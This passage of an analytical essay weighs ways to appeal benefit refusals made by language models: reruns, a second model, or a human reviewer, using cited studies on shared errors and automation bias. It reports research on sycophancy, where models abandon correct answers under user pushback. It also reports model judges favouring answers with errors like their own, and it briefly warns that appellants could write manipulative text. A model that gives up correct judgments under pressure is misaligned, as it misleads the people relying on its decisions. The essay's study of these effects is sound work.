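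*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) calculates how much can be learned about the value of voting by running a model twice on each case in a set with known answers. If the model is right 90% of the time and its two runs agree on 94% of cases, the majority of three runs could be right anywhere between 88.8% and 92.8% of the time. Accuracy and agreement guarantee a gain from voting only if cases where exactly one run is right are more than twice as common as cases where both are wrong. Here exactly one run is right in 6% of cases and both are wrong in 7%, so the agency cannot be sure that voting would help.

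Tests on real models have found little gain from voting. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, taking the majority of three answers to contract questions tripled the cost, and none of the four models tested this way showed a gain distinguishable from zero. When 93 of the questions were asked twelve times each, those that a model got wrong in the same way every time accounted for 42% of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong or unusable answers and 74% of Jev's.

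In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times. The most common answer was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other, although voting raised average accuracy slightly because it helped a lot on a few questions. The questions were so hard that the models usually got them wrong. Most benefit claims are easier, but the claims a model wrongly refuses are the ones it finds hard.

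Voting again does not help much either. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) had models plan workflows and choose a plan by majority vote. In one setting, a wrong plan won on 25 tasks, and an independent second round of votes chose the same wrong plan on 24 of them. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models stood in for voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Using five runs instead of one did not detectably change the errors for the worst-served group.

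Some errors recur every time a model is rerun, and these do not seem to become less common in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question they had got wrong another 15 times and counted the error as self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning. In the Qwen and Llama models they tested, other errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. If that holds for benefit claims, buying a larger model would make the agency's first decisions more accurate but its reruns less useful, since a larger share of the remaining errors would recur.

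### Reapplying as an informal appeal

An agency that lets people reapply as often as they like is in effect applying the any-grant rule to those who persist. Someone whose claim the model grants on one run in twenty has a 64% chance of at least one grant in twenty applications. This favours people with the time and stubbornness to keep trying, who may not be the ones the model wrongly refused. An exhausted carer may give up after one refusal, and reapplying doesn't help a carer whose claim the model refuses on every run.

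Giving every appellant the same number of reruns is fairer than letting the number vary. To enforce the limit, the agency has to link new applications to old ones and run the model again only when something in the case has changed. It can't ban repeat applications outright, because people's circumstances change.

### Can an appellant end up worse off?

If the payment is all or nothing, someone who has been refused loses only time by asking for a rerun. But if the model refuses her again, it may do so for different reasons, which would give her something else to argue against.

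Rerunning the model raises different problems when the award can vary in size. Suppose the agency paid carers by the hour, and the first run counted 32 hours when the carer had claimed 40. A rerun might count 36, or 28. If the newest result stands, she could lose money she already has, so people with good cases may decide not to appeal. If the agency promises never to lower an award on appeal, nobody loses by appealing, but only the increases take effect, so reruns would raise awards that were already right. Taking the middle figure of several reruns avoids this upward drift, but like a majority vote it cannot correct an error that the model repeats. Whichever rule the agency chooses, it should tell people before they appeal.

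### The same file or corrected facts

Correcting the file and running the model on the new version is often a better remedy than rerunning it on the old one. The model grants 90% of eligible claims. Once a clerk adds the skipped sheet of the carer's diary, for example, she has about a 90% chance of success if her claim is no harder than average, compared with 30% for a rerun after a wrong refusal.

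*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence that should, by decision makers' own standards, lead them to reverse a decision: wrong facts about the person, overlooked evidence that would change the outcome, and conflicting predictions from models with equally good support. Wrong facts and overlooked evidence call for a change to the file. A rerun on the same file can only produce something like conflicting predictions. If two runs of one model disagree about the same file, the decision maker has little reason to prefer the refusal just because it came first.

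Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a past decision from changing one's circumstances to get a better decision in future. Adding the missing diary sheet contests the refusal, whereas caring for more hours from next month would support a new claim. They also suggest letting people try their own "what if" versions of a case on the model a limited number of times. The carer could find out whether "watched over Mum" gets a different answer from "sat with Mum". A language model may change its answer by chance, so the agency would have to run each version several times before she could tell whether the wording made a difference. Without a limit, people could keep trying until they found wording that got the claim approved.

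The carer needs to know what is in the file to correct it, so the refusal letter should list the facts the model used. Someone also has to check new evidence, because the model may treat a forged diary the same as a real one. If the corrected file leads to a grant, it is worth rerunning the old file a few times too. If the old file still produces refusals, the missing sheet probably caused the original refusal, and the agency should look for other claims that went through the same scanner.

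### When the model sees its first answer or the appellant's arguments

A rerun gives the model no sign that there has been an appeal. This fits Shavell's assumption that the reviewer draws no conclusion from the appeal itself. The agency could instead show the model its refusal and the appellant's reply and ask it to reconsider. The appellant would then have some say, but research on how models respond to challenges suggests two opposite problems.

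In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked for a final answer. The model's earlier answer was visible in some trials and hidden in others. The model also saw advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, that agreed with the earlier answer, disagreed with it or was blank. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed 32.5% of its answers when the earlier one was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the earlier one was visible and the advice was blank.

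The same model also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By the rules of probability, its confidence should fall to 63%. When Gemma's earlier answer was hidden from it, its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take it to about 37%, low enough to switch. Gemma gave roughly the right weight to advice that agreed with its answer. GPT-4o showed both tendencies too. These are older models, and the questions were trivia.

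*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It replayed a question and the model's answer with and without one line of pushback, and compared the results. On short moral dilemmas, the effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger where the model's own answers had been split than where they had always agreed. Opus 5 was the exception, and its answers did not shift. Pushback therefore tends to work best on cases such as borderline claims, where a rerun might well give a different result anyway.

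When challenged on an arithmetic problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually worked it out again. Under most forms of pushback, 85% to 94% of the replies that reworked the problem ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave way without showing any working, and when the user stated the opposite view, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

Showing a model its earlier answer can be a particular problem for people refused by chance. Huang and Zhang looked at answers that a model gave on only a minority of its runs. When nobody challenged such an answer, a model that could see it changed it about half as often as a fresh run gave a different one, and about 40% as often when the answer came with written reasons. If the carer's refusal was a fluke, showing the model its own letter could cut her chance of a different result by more than half.

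Challenging a model's answer without giving a reason can still lead it to correct errors. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When it had room for a long reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones. When limited to 96 tokens, it corrected 12% and abandoned 8%, and its accuracy did not improve.

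Lee also shows that a challenge raises accuracy when the share of answers that were right to begin with is less than c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers that a challenge corrects and k is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. For the long replies, this threshold is 76%. Of the agency's 600 appealed refusals, 60% are right. If the agency's model behaved like Qwen3-4B, a challenge would correct 104 wrong refusals and make 49 wrong grants, compared with 72 and 12 for a rerun. Of all 4,200 refusals, 86% are right, so challenging every one would lower accuracy.

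Other tests are less encouraging. *Not One Belief* (2026), which used short factual questions, found that challenging a model without giving a reason turned right answers into wrong ones, and that neither challenging it nor asking again corrected wrong answers. The results may differ because a model can work through a reasoning problem again, but asking again does not supply a fact it does not know. Deciding a benefit claim takes both reasoning and factual knowledge.

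The agency wants a model that ignores bare insistence but responds to evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures the two behaviors separately and argues that training a model to resist pressure should not reduce its ability to update. Emotional appeals seem less of a danger than disagreement. In the invented immigration cases of *The Paradox of Robustness*, six of the eight models did not shift at all in response to an emotional story, and only Llama-3-8B shifted by more than three percentage points.

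The safest design is probably to add the appellant's new facts and arguments to the file, leave out the refusal and its reasons, and run the claim as if it were new. An argument can sometimes correct an error that the model would repeat if it were rerun on the same file. For example, if the carer points out that the law counts watching over someone who would be unsafe alone, the model may start counting it too. But people with a good adviser will write better arguments, and some appellants may write sentences meant to manipulate the model.

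### The case for and against

Reruns are cheap and quick. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Claude Sonnet 5 typically took three seconds to read a contract and answer 17 questions about it, at a cost of about one cent. GPT-6 Astra typically took 21 seconds and cost nine cents. Benefit files may be longer, but at those prices five reruns for all 600 appellants would cost less than $300. A same-day answer matters a lot to someone without an income.

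Reruns can also treat appellants equally. Everyone gets the same model and the same number of runs, regardless of which official is on duty or how well the appellant writes. But the agency has to make sure the model actually runs again. Some systems store earlier answers in a cache and return them when the same request comes in again, so an appellant might get her old refusal back. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* bypassed the cache when it had the model Luna repeat 82 judgments, and Luna gave the same answer on 71 of them.

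Reruns may be most useful for testing how consistently the model refuses an application. In the example, five reruns would produce at least one grant in 172 of the 600 appeals, and 141 of those appellants were wrongly refused. An official who read only those 172 files would cover less than a third of the appeals but more than half of the wrongly refused appellants. The agency could also run this test before sending a refusal. Reruns can show that a model is unfit for the job. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had two small models rank people by vulnerability, and the correlations between rankings from independent runs varied from near zero to moderate.

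The other 428 people who appealed would get six refusals, counting the original, though 99 of them meet the conditions. If only split cases went to an official, the refusals of these 99 people would stand.

A rerun can also look like a hearing when there has been none. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look". It covers whether people can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. A rerun is prompt, but nobody has considered the carer's appeal, even though she would get a letter with new reasons that reads like a considered reply.

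That could do real harm. If the letter says that the agency has reviewed her claim and upheld its decision, she may give up before she reaches anyone who would notice the missing diary sheet. The risk is greater where people must ask the office that refused them to reconsider before they can go to a tribunal, as British benefit claimants must, because an automatic rerun could easily replace that stage. An agency that offers reruns should describe them as automatic rechecks, say that no person has looked at the claim, and leave the deadline for a full appeal unchanged.

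## Sending the appeal to a different model

If the agency's model treats "sat with Mum so she wouldn't wander off" as company rather than supervision on every run, a rerun won't help the carer. A different model might read the sentence correctly, or it might make the same mistake. An agency that buys a second model for appeals is paying for it to correct the first model's mistakes, and the two models' accuracy rates alone don't show how often it will.

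### What a second model can correct

Let s be the chance that the second model is wrong on a case that the first got wrong. It then corrects a share 1 − s of the wrong refusals it receives. If each model is wrong on 10% of cases, the second is wrong where the first is right on 10% × (1 − s) of all cases. The first is right on 90% of cases, so the second turns a share (1 − s)/9 of right refusals into wrong grants.

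Suppose the invented agency sends its 600 appeals to a second model that is also 90% accurate. If the two models' errors are independent, s is 10%. If the second model is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, s is 50%. The same formula applies to a rerun, with s at 70%, because the agency's model repeats a wrong refusal 70% of the time.

| Who decides the appeal | s | Wrong refusals corrected (of 240) | Wrong grants made (of 360) | Share of repeated refusals that are wrong |
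|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, rerun once | 70% | 72 | 12 | 33% |
| Second model, half of errors shared | 50% | 120 | 20 | 26% |
| Second model, independent errors | 10% | 216 | 36 | 7% |

Every row has six corrections for each wrongly granted appeal, so the rows differ only in how many decisions change. A second model of equal accuracy does better than a rerun only if it repeats fewer than 70% of the first model's errors.

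The agency can measure s using the claims that officials decided for its accuracy test. It runs both models on each claim and counts how many of the claims the first got wrong the second also got wrong. The sample has to be large because only the first model's errors are used to estimate s. A thousand eligible claims would yield about 100 wrong refusals, and if s were really 50%, the estimate would usually fall between 40% and 60%. The agency should also count how often the second model grants claims that the first rightly refused.

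How often two models agree is a poor measure of how useful the second is for appeals. Two models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases if their errors are independent and on 90% if they share half of their errors. At a given accuracy, the more the second model agrees with the first, the less useful it is.

Most research reports the correlation between errors instead of s. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the link between them. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation, then

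chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have equal accuracy A, the second corrects a share A(1 − ρ) of the first's errors. The table row where the models share half of their errors corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.44.

A more accurate second model is a safer choice. Gorbett and colleagues use the example of a first model that is wrong on 10% of cases and a second that is wrong on 5%. Both would then be wrong on between 0.5% of cases (if their errors are independent) and 5% (if their errors overlap completely). Even with complete overlap, the second model would correct 120 of the 240 wrong refusals and make no wrong grants. An agency with such a model could also use it for first decisions, but cost could be a good reason not to, since the agency would have to pay for the better model on 10,000 claims instead of 600.

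### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

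The study shows that models tend to give the same wrong answers, but an agency can't use its percentages, such as 60%, as values of s in the table. They cover only questions that both models got wrong, whereas an appeal starts from a case that the first model got wrong and the second may get right. Also, when the only outcomes are grant and refuse, two wrong decisions on the same claim always match.

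Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often two models agree than independent models with the same accuracies would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Later work finds the same in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The three were 91% to 93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models that were right about two-thirds of the time. By the formula above, each of the strong models would correct about 40% of another's errors, and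 each of the small ones about 53%. The strong models make far fewer errors, so an agency should still prefer them for first decisions. But in the invented agency, a correlation of 0.56 would mean 95 corrections and 16 wrong grants, closer to the result of a rerun than to that of independent errors.

Some of the growing agreement between models is harmless. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models score call transcripts, then replaced two of the models with their September 2026 successors. Agreement between models from different suppliers rose but remained incomplete. The newer models counted transcript length more accurately, so they agreed more partly because they were more often right.

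### Another supplier or another kind of system

Buying from another supplier does less to produce different errors than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different suppliers and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal state to tell whether it treated a statement as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an agency would learn much more from testing particular pairs than from knowing which companies made them.

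An agency with too few known-answer cases to test every candidate could draw up a shortlist using the method in Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers that share more structure compress better as a pair. Models whose answers had less in common, after allowing for length and the mix of characters, also chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests. When groups of five models picked this way decided by majority vote, they gave about one in ten fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, and nobody has tried the method on benefit claims.

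Using a much weaker model is another way to get different errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But if the agency's second model was wrong on 34% of claims, the average for the small models, and its errors had that low correlation with the first model's, it would correct about 135 of the 240 wrong refusals and make about 118 wrong grants. Nearly half of its reversals would be wrong.

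A model with a different design may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with Jev, which returns only a choice and its probability. The study took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about in each of seven sets of graded texts and checked three language models' verdicts on the same 84 items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the models' errors were independent. For more expensive language models, the figure was 94.8%. Some of these errors are debatable, because the human graders disagreed on most of the items that more than one person graded. On a set of yes-or-no questions about medical chatbot replies, the language models repeated 44.4% of the most confident errors of the Decider, a similar system from Perplexity, compared with 24.8% expected.

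Rerunning these systems would have changed few verdicts, because Jev and the language model Luna usually repeated theirs, and the Decider returned identical verdicts and probabilities on every item it was rerun on. So neither a rerun nor a differently built model would have corrected many of Jev's most confident errors. The study also tested letting Jev or the Decider handle the cases where its confidence was high and pass the rest to a language model. This saved money, but with the cheaper language models it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single system, even when the researchers set the cut-off with hindsight.

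A program of coded rules differs from a language model much more than Jev does. It can add up hours, compare dates and apply a threshold without mistakes, but it can't tell whether sitting with someone counts as care. A person has to enter that answer, or a language model has to extract it from the file. If the agency's first model supplies the 24 hours, the coded rules will repeat the wrong refusal. The two systems therefore check each other best on conditions that depend on numbers and dates. None of these studies paired a language model with coded rules, so we don't know how much the two systems' errors overlap.

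### Other instructions

Rewording the instructions seems to have little effect on how many errors models share. Hossain and colleagues asked models either to choose between two answers directly or to rate each one first. Models using the same format did not share more errors than models using different formats. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) also found about the same overlap in errors under three wordings.

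Changing what the instructions say can matter a great deal, because every model that follows an outdated threshold will refuse the carer. The agency could have someone write the second model's instructions directly from the legislation, without looking at the first set. A missing page is harder to deal with, because until someone corrects the file, a second model will also count 24 hours.

### What the second model sees and whose decision counts

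Two of the studies suggest that the agency should send the second model only the case file, rather than show it the refusal letter and ask whether the refusal is right. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers written by 39 others, without an answer key. Models gave higher marks to those that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a marker overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The second model is therefore likely to accept a refusal based on an error it would also make.

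In a blind review, the reviewer does not see the first decision or its reasons. A blind second model can still make the same errors as the first, but the refusal letter can't influence it. If the two decisions differ, the agency can compare the reasons.

The first model has already refused everyone who appeals, so an appeal is useful only if the second model's grant can overturn that refusal or lead to a further step, such as a deciding vote by a third model. If all three models were 90% accurate and their errors independent, requiring both the second and the third to grant the appeal would reduce the corrections from 216 to 194 and the wrong grants from 36 to 4.

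Different models often make the same errors, so combining their votes helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli had nine models from seven developers vote on how the second sentence related to the first in 1,000 pairs of sentences, and checked the results against the majority view of 100 people. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. The best member beat the panel on two other sets of questions. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

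An agency can't predict the effect of adding a third model from error figures for pairs of models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that sets of models with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can differ in how often all of them are wrong together. This rate limits accuracy, because no vote or other rule for picking one of the models' answers can be right when they are all wrong. When Chen tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, all of them failed on the same 17. If the invented agency's two models share half their errors, both are wrong on 5% of claims, so no way of choosing between them can exceed 95% accuracy. Choosing well is also difficult. Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of the strengths of 15 models and asked it to pick the best one for each question, and it picked the same model every time.

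The agency could instead send cases where the models disagree to an official. If the models share half their errors, they would disagree on 140 of the 600 appeals, and 120 of those people would meet the conditions. Under the earlier assumptions, five reruns would pick out 141 people who meet the conditions, but with 31 false alarms instead of 20. The second model may find people whom the first refuses on every run, which reruns cannot do. Both models would refuse the other 120 wrongly refused people, and the two refusals would look like strong evidence against them.

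### The objection to using one model everywhere

An appeal matters more when a refusal in one place makes refusals elsewhere more likely. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision, such as an employer favouring applicants who like puns, does not usually wrong the person it excludes. The moral problem comes when many employers or lenders use the same program, because it then shuts the same people out of many opportunities. Their objection also covers different programs built on the same data, so changing suppliers might not solve the problem. They suggest breaking up the pattern, for example by adding some randomness to decisions.

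The carer might apply for a carer's payment, help with rent and a reduction in local tax. If three offices handle these claims with the same model and it misreads her diary each time, she gets none of them, and an appeal to that model will probably fail too.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared program need not increase the number of people shut out. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether employers use one program or ninety. A shared program changes who those ten are, and its bias may be easier to spot and fix than the combined effects of ninety programs. They accept that the argument changes if each employer hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, since a candidate then has a better chance with several programs than with one.

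Benefits usually work like the threshold case, because everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the payment. Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is therefore little help to the carer. But using several models also gives ineligible people more chances of being wrongly approved, just as repeated reruns do.

A shared model matters more when it judges the same people more than once. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used records from pymetrics, which supplies hiring tests to employers, to check whether the same people kept losing out. It compared how often an applicant was rejected everywhere they applied with how often that would happen if each employer had judged a different, randomly chosen applicant. Some employers did share a model, but the effect was limited because very few people applied to two of them. Benefit claimants are more likely to be judged by the same model again,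 because they often claim several payments and can't apply to another government.

Different models may not help much either. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms advertising the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms chose their models at random, about 20% of applicants still got none, compared with less than 1% if each firm had picked applicants at random. Some of those 20% may have been unsuitable.

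### A model that learned from past reversals

An agency could also design its second model to use the mistakes that earlier appeals exposed. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system that did this for online sellers' appeals against penalties, such as a ban for selling expired food. One human reviewer had rejected each appeal, and a second had checked the rejection and sometimes overturned it. The system split past cases into the evidence, the checks each reviewer made, the conclusions drawn from those checks, and the decision. For a new appeal, it retrieved similar past cases and worked out which checks had led the second reviewer to overturn the first. The researchers did not retrain the underlying language model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, so the lessons came from the stored cases.

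The second reviewers had often overturned decisions because they checked something the first had not, such as whether a supplier was genuine. The system could therefore approve, reject or ask for more information, naming the missing evidence. The language model alone matched the second reviewer on 70.8% of the test appeals. Allowing it to ask for more information raised this to 87.5%, and the full system reached 95.8%. Showing the model similar past cases without breaking them down lowered the match to 63.0%.

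Du and colleagues describe only 27 appeals, of which 19 ended in a reversal, so a rule that overturned every rejection would have matched the outcome in 70% of them. The scores of 70.8% and 95.8% correspond to 17 and 23 cases out of 24, which suggests that three appeals are missing from those comparisons and that the improvement came from just six cases. With 23 matches out of 24, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 80%.

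The system then handled 136 live appeals over four weeks and matched the second reviewer on 132. It reinstated 47 sellers, all of whom the human reviewer had also reinstated. This is better evidence than the small test, but it measures agreement with a reviewer, who can also be wrong. In both tests, a request by the system for more information could count as a match when the reviewer had relied on internal tools the system lacked.

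The second review is also not blind, because the system starts from the first reviewer's grounds for rejection and looks for checks that would settle them. It could have repeated the first reviewer's mistakes, although the live results show little sign of that. For the carer, the request for more information would be the most useful part. If a second model found no weekend entries in her diary, it could request the missing sheet before deciding.

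## Sending the appeal to a person

A person who takes over the carer's appeal can phone her and ask why her diary has no weekends, which a rerun can't do. But a reviewer can also glance at the refusal and sign it, and the two kinds of review look the same from outside.

### What a person can add

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when someone looked into the result. A file rarely shows that one of its facts belongs to another person or that a page is missing, so someone has to check with the claimant, a doctor or another office.

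A conversation can also bring out facts that the claimant did not know were relevant. The carer wrote that she "sat with Mum so she wouldn't wander off". A reviewer who knows the law could ask what happens when nobody is there, and learn that her mother has twice walked out into traffic, which the carer had no reason to put in a diary of hours.

Some facts are so unusual that nobody designed the system to use them. Psychologists call them broken-leg cues, after Paul Meehl's example of a professor who a formula predicts will go to the cinema, although he has just broken his leg. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that ranks patients for kidney transplants. The program may sensibly count the distance between donor and patient, but Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might decide to treat distance differently for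 a patient there. Similarly, a reviewer who has heard that the carer's threshold fell to 20 hours in April can see that the model's instructions are out of date and tell whoever writes them.

A reviewer can also take responsibility for the result by signing the decision, explaining it to a tribunal and answering for it to a manager. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, along with the absence of bias. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which people who want to replace flawed human deciders with machines tend to overlook.

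A person who can notice a relevant fact that the model missed, such as a broken leg, can also be swayed by things that should not count. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, separates information that judges can see and the program cannot, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. A reviewer who phones the carer will learn more about her case but will also hear whether she is polite, which should not affect the decision.

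### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

People who check a machine's output tend to accept it even when they have the information to see that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. It is also well documented that people ignore good advice because it comes from a machine, so the size and direction of the bias depend on the setting.

In one large experiment, a warning did not make people more sceptical of a program's advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a program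 that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair program's. The fair program reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Participants' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, so some may have followed the biased program because they expected it to choose applicants who would perform well.

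In a real admissions office, by contrast, the model's score hardly mattered. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university on 19,545 applications. They built two models of similar accuracy that scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw for each application. The models disagreed about 73% of applicants, by two points on average. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The true effect could be as large as about one percentage point, which would matter because officers admitted only about 4% of the applicants the models disagreed about. Still, the officers clearly did not just follow the score.

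These admissions officers had recommendation letters that the models had not seen, and the score was a rough signal to help them set priorities. A refusal letter is more persuasive than a score because it gives reasons for its conclusion. An appeals officer who reads the letter first is probably at greater risk of automation bias than the admissions officers were.

Whether reviewers disagree with the machine in the right cases matters more than how often they disagree. Lee and colleagues summarise field studies with mixed results. Staff who screened calls about child welfare were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override the recommended bail decision and set harsher terms for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring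 an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override risk scores, that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is little evidence on when an override helps.

### The invented agency's appeals

Suppose the agency gives its 600 appeals to an official who does not see the refusal letter. She overturns 75% of the 240 wrong refusals and 14% of the 360 correct ones. If she sees the letter and half the time upholds the refusal without forming her own view, both rates halve. These rates are invented, like the rest of the example.

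| Who decides the appeal | Wrong refusals corrected (of 240) | Wrong grants made (of 360) | Share of repeated refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, rerun once | 72 | 12 | 33% |
| Second model, half of errors shared | 120 | 20 | 26% |
| Official who has not seen the refusal | 180 | 50 | 16% |
| Official who defers half the time | 90 | 25 | 31% |

Compared with the second model, the blind official corrects 60 more wrong refusals and makes 30 more wrong grants. Leaving cost aside, an agency should prefer her if it thinks a wrong refusal is at least half as bad as a wrong grant. The deferential official corrects fewer wrong refusals than the second model and makes more wrong grants. She leaves only five fewer wrong decisions standing than a rerun does, and she costs far more.

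Halving both numbers assumes that she defers at random. If she were like the child welfare staff and deferred on 30% of the wrong refusals and 70% of the right ones, she would make 126 corrections and only 15 wrong grants, and seeing the letter might be worth the lost corrections. If those percentages were swapped, she would make 54 corrections and 35 wrong grants. The reversal rate would be 24% in the first case and 15% in the second, but an agency can't tell from it which kind of reviewer it has, because the rate doesn't measure who was right.

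### Time, power and disagreement

Reading a file properly takes hours. Nevada planned to have an AI tool draft rulings in disputes over unemployment benefits, and AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes the aim of cutting the ruling process "from three hours to five minutes". At three hours each, the invented agency's 600 appeals would take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one official. At five minutes each, they would take 50 hours, which is too little time to phone all 600 carers, let alone check their diaries.

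The Nevada plan also made it easier for a referee to accept the draft than to reject it. A referee who accepted the draft would sign and issue it, while one who rejected it would have to revise it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. An investigation might well improve the tool, but it also gives a busy referee a reason to sign the draft as written.

A Dutch benefits tool called Avola raises a similar worry. According to the official register, caseworkers have the final say. A member of a civil society organisation told a researcher mapping the system for *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers make those decisions. They may be short of time, and they may have to justify departures from Avola's recommendation in writing to quality assurance staff. This is an outsider's concern, and nobody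 has measured how these pressures affect decisions. But if a caseworker accepts a recommendation based on out-of-date records because departing from it is too much trouble, someone who qualifies could go without the benefit.

Some reviewers lack the power to change the result. A reviewer who has to follow the same outdated instructions as the model will refuse the carer's claim too, however carefully she reads it. Informal limits also matter. Professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues in follow-up interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An official whose manager watches the benefits budget might do the same.

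Reviewers also disagree with one another. Huq gives the example of US federal sentencing, where detailed guidelines once bound judges. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Asylum judges differ too. In the invented agency, the average rates of 75% and 14% could come from one official who corrects 90% of wrong refusals and wrongly overturns 24% of correct ones, and a colleague whose rates are 60% and 4%. The carer's chance would then depend heavily on which official handled her file. With a model, the result can instead vary between runs.

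### Green's argument that oversight rules fail

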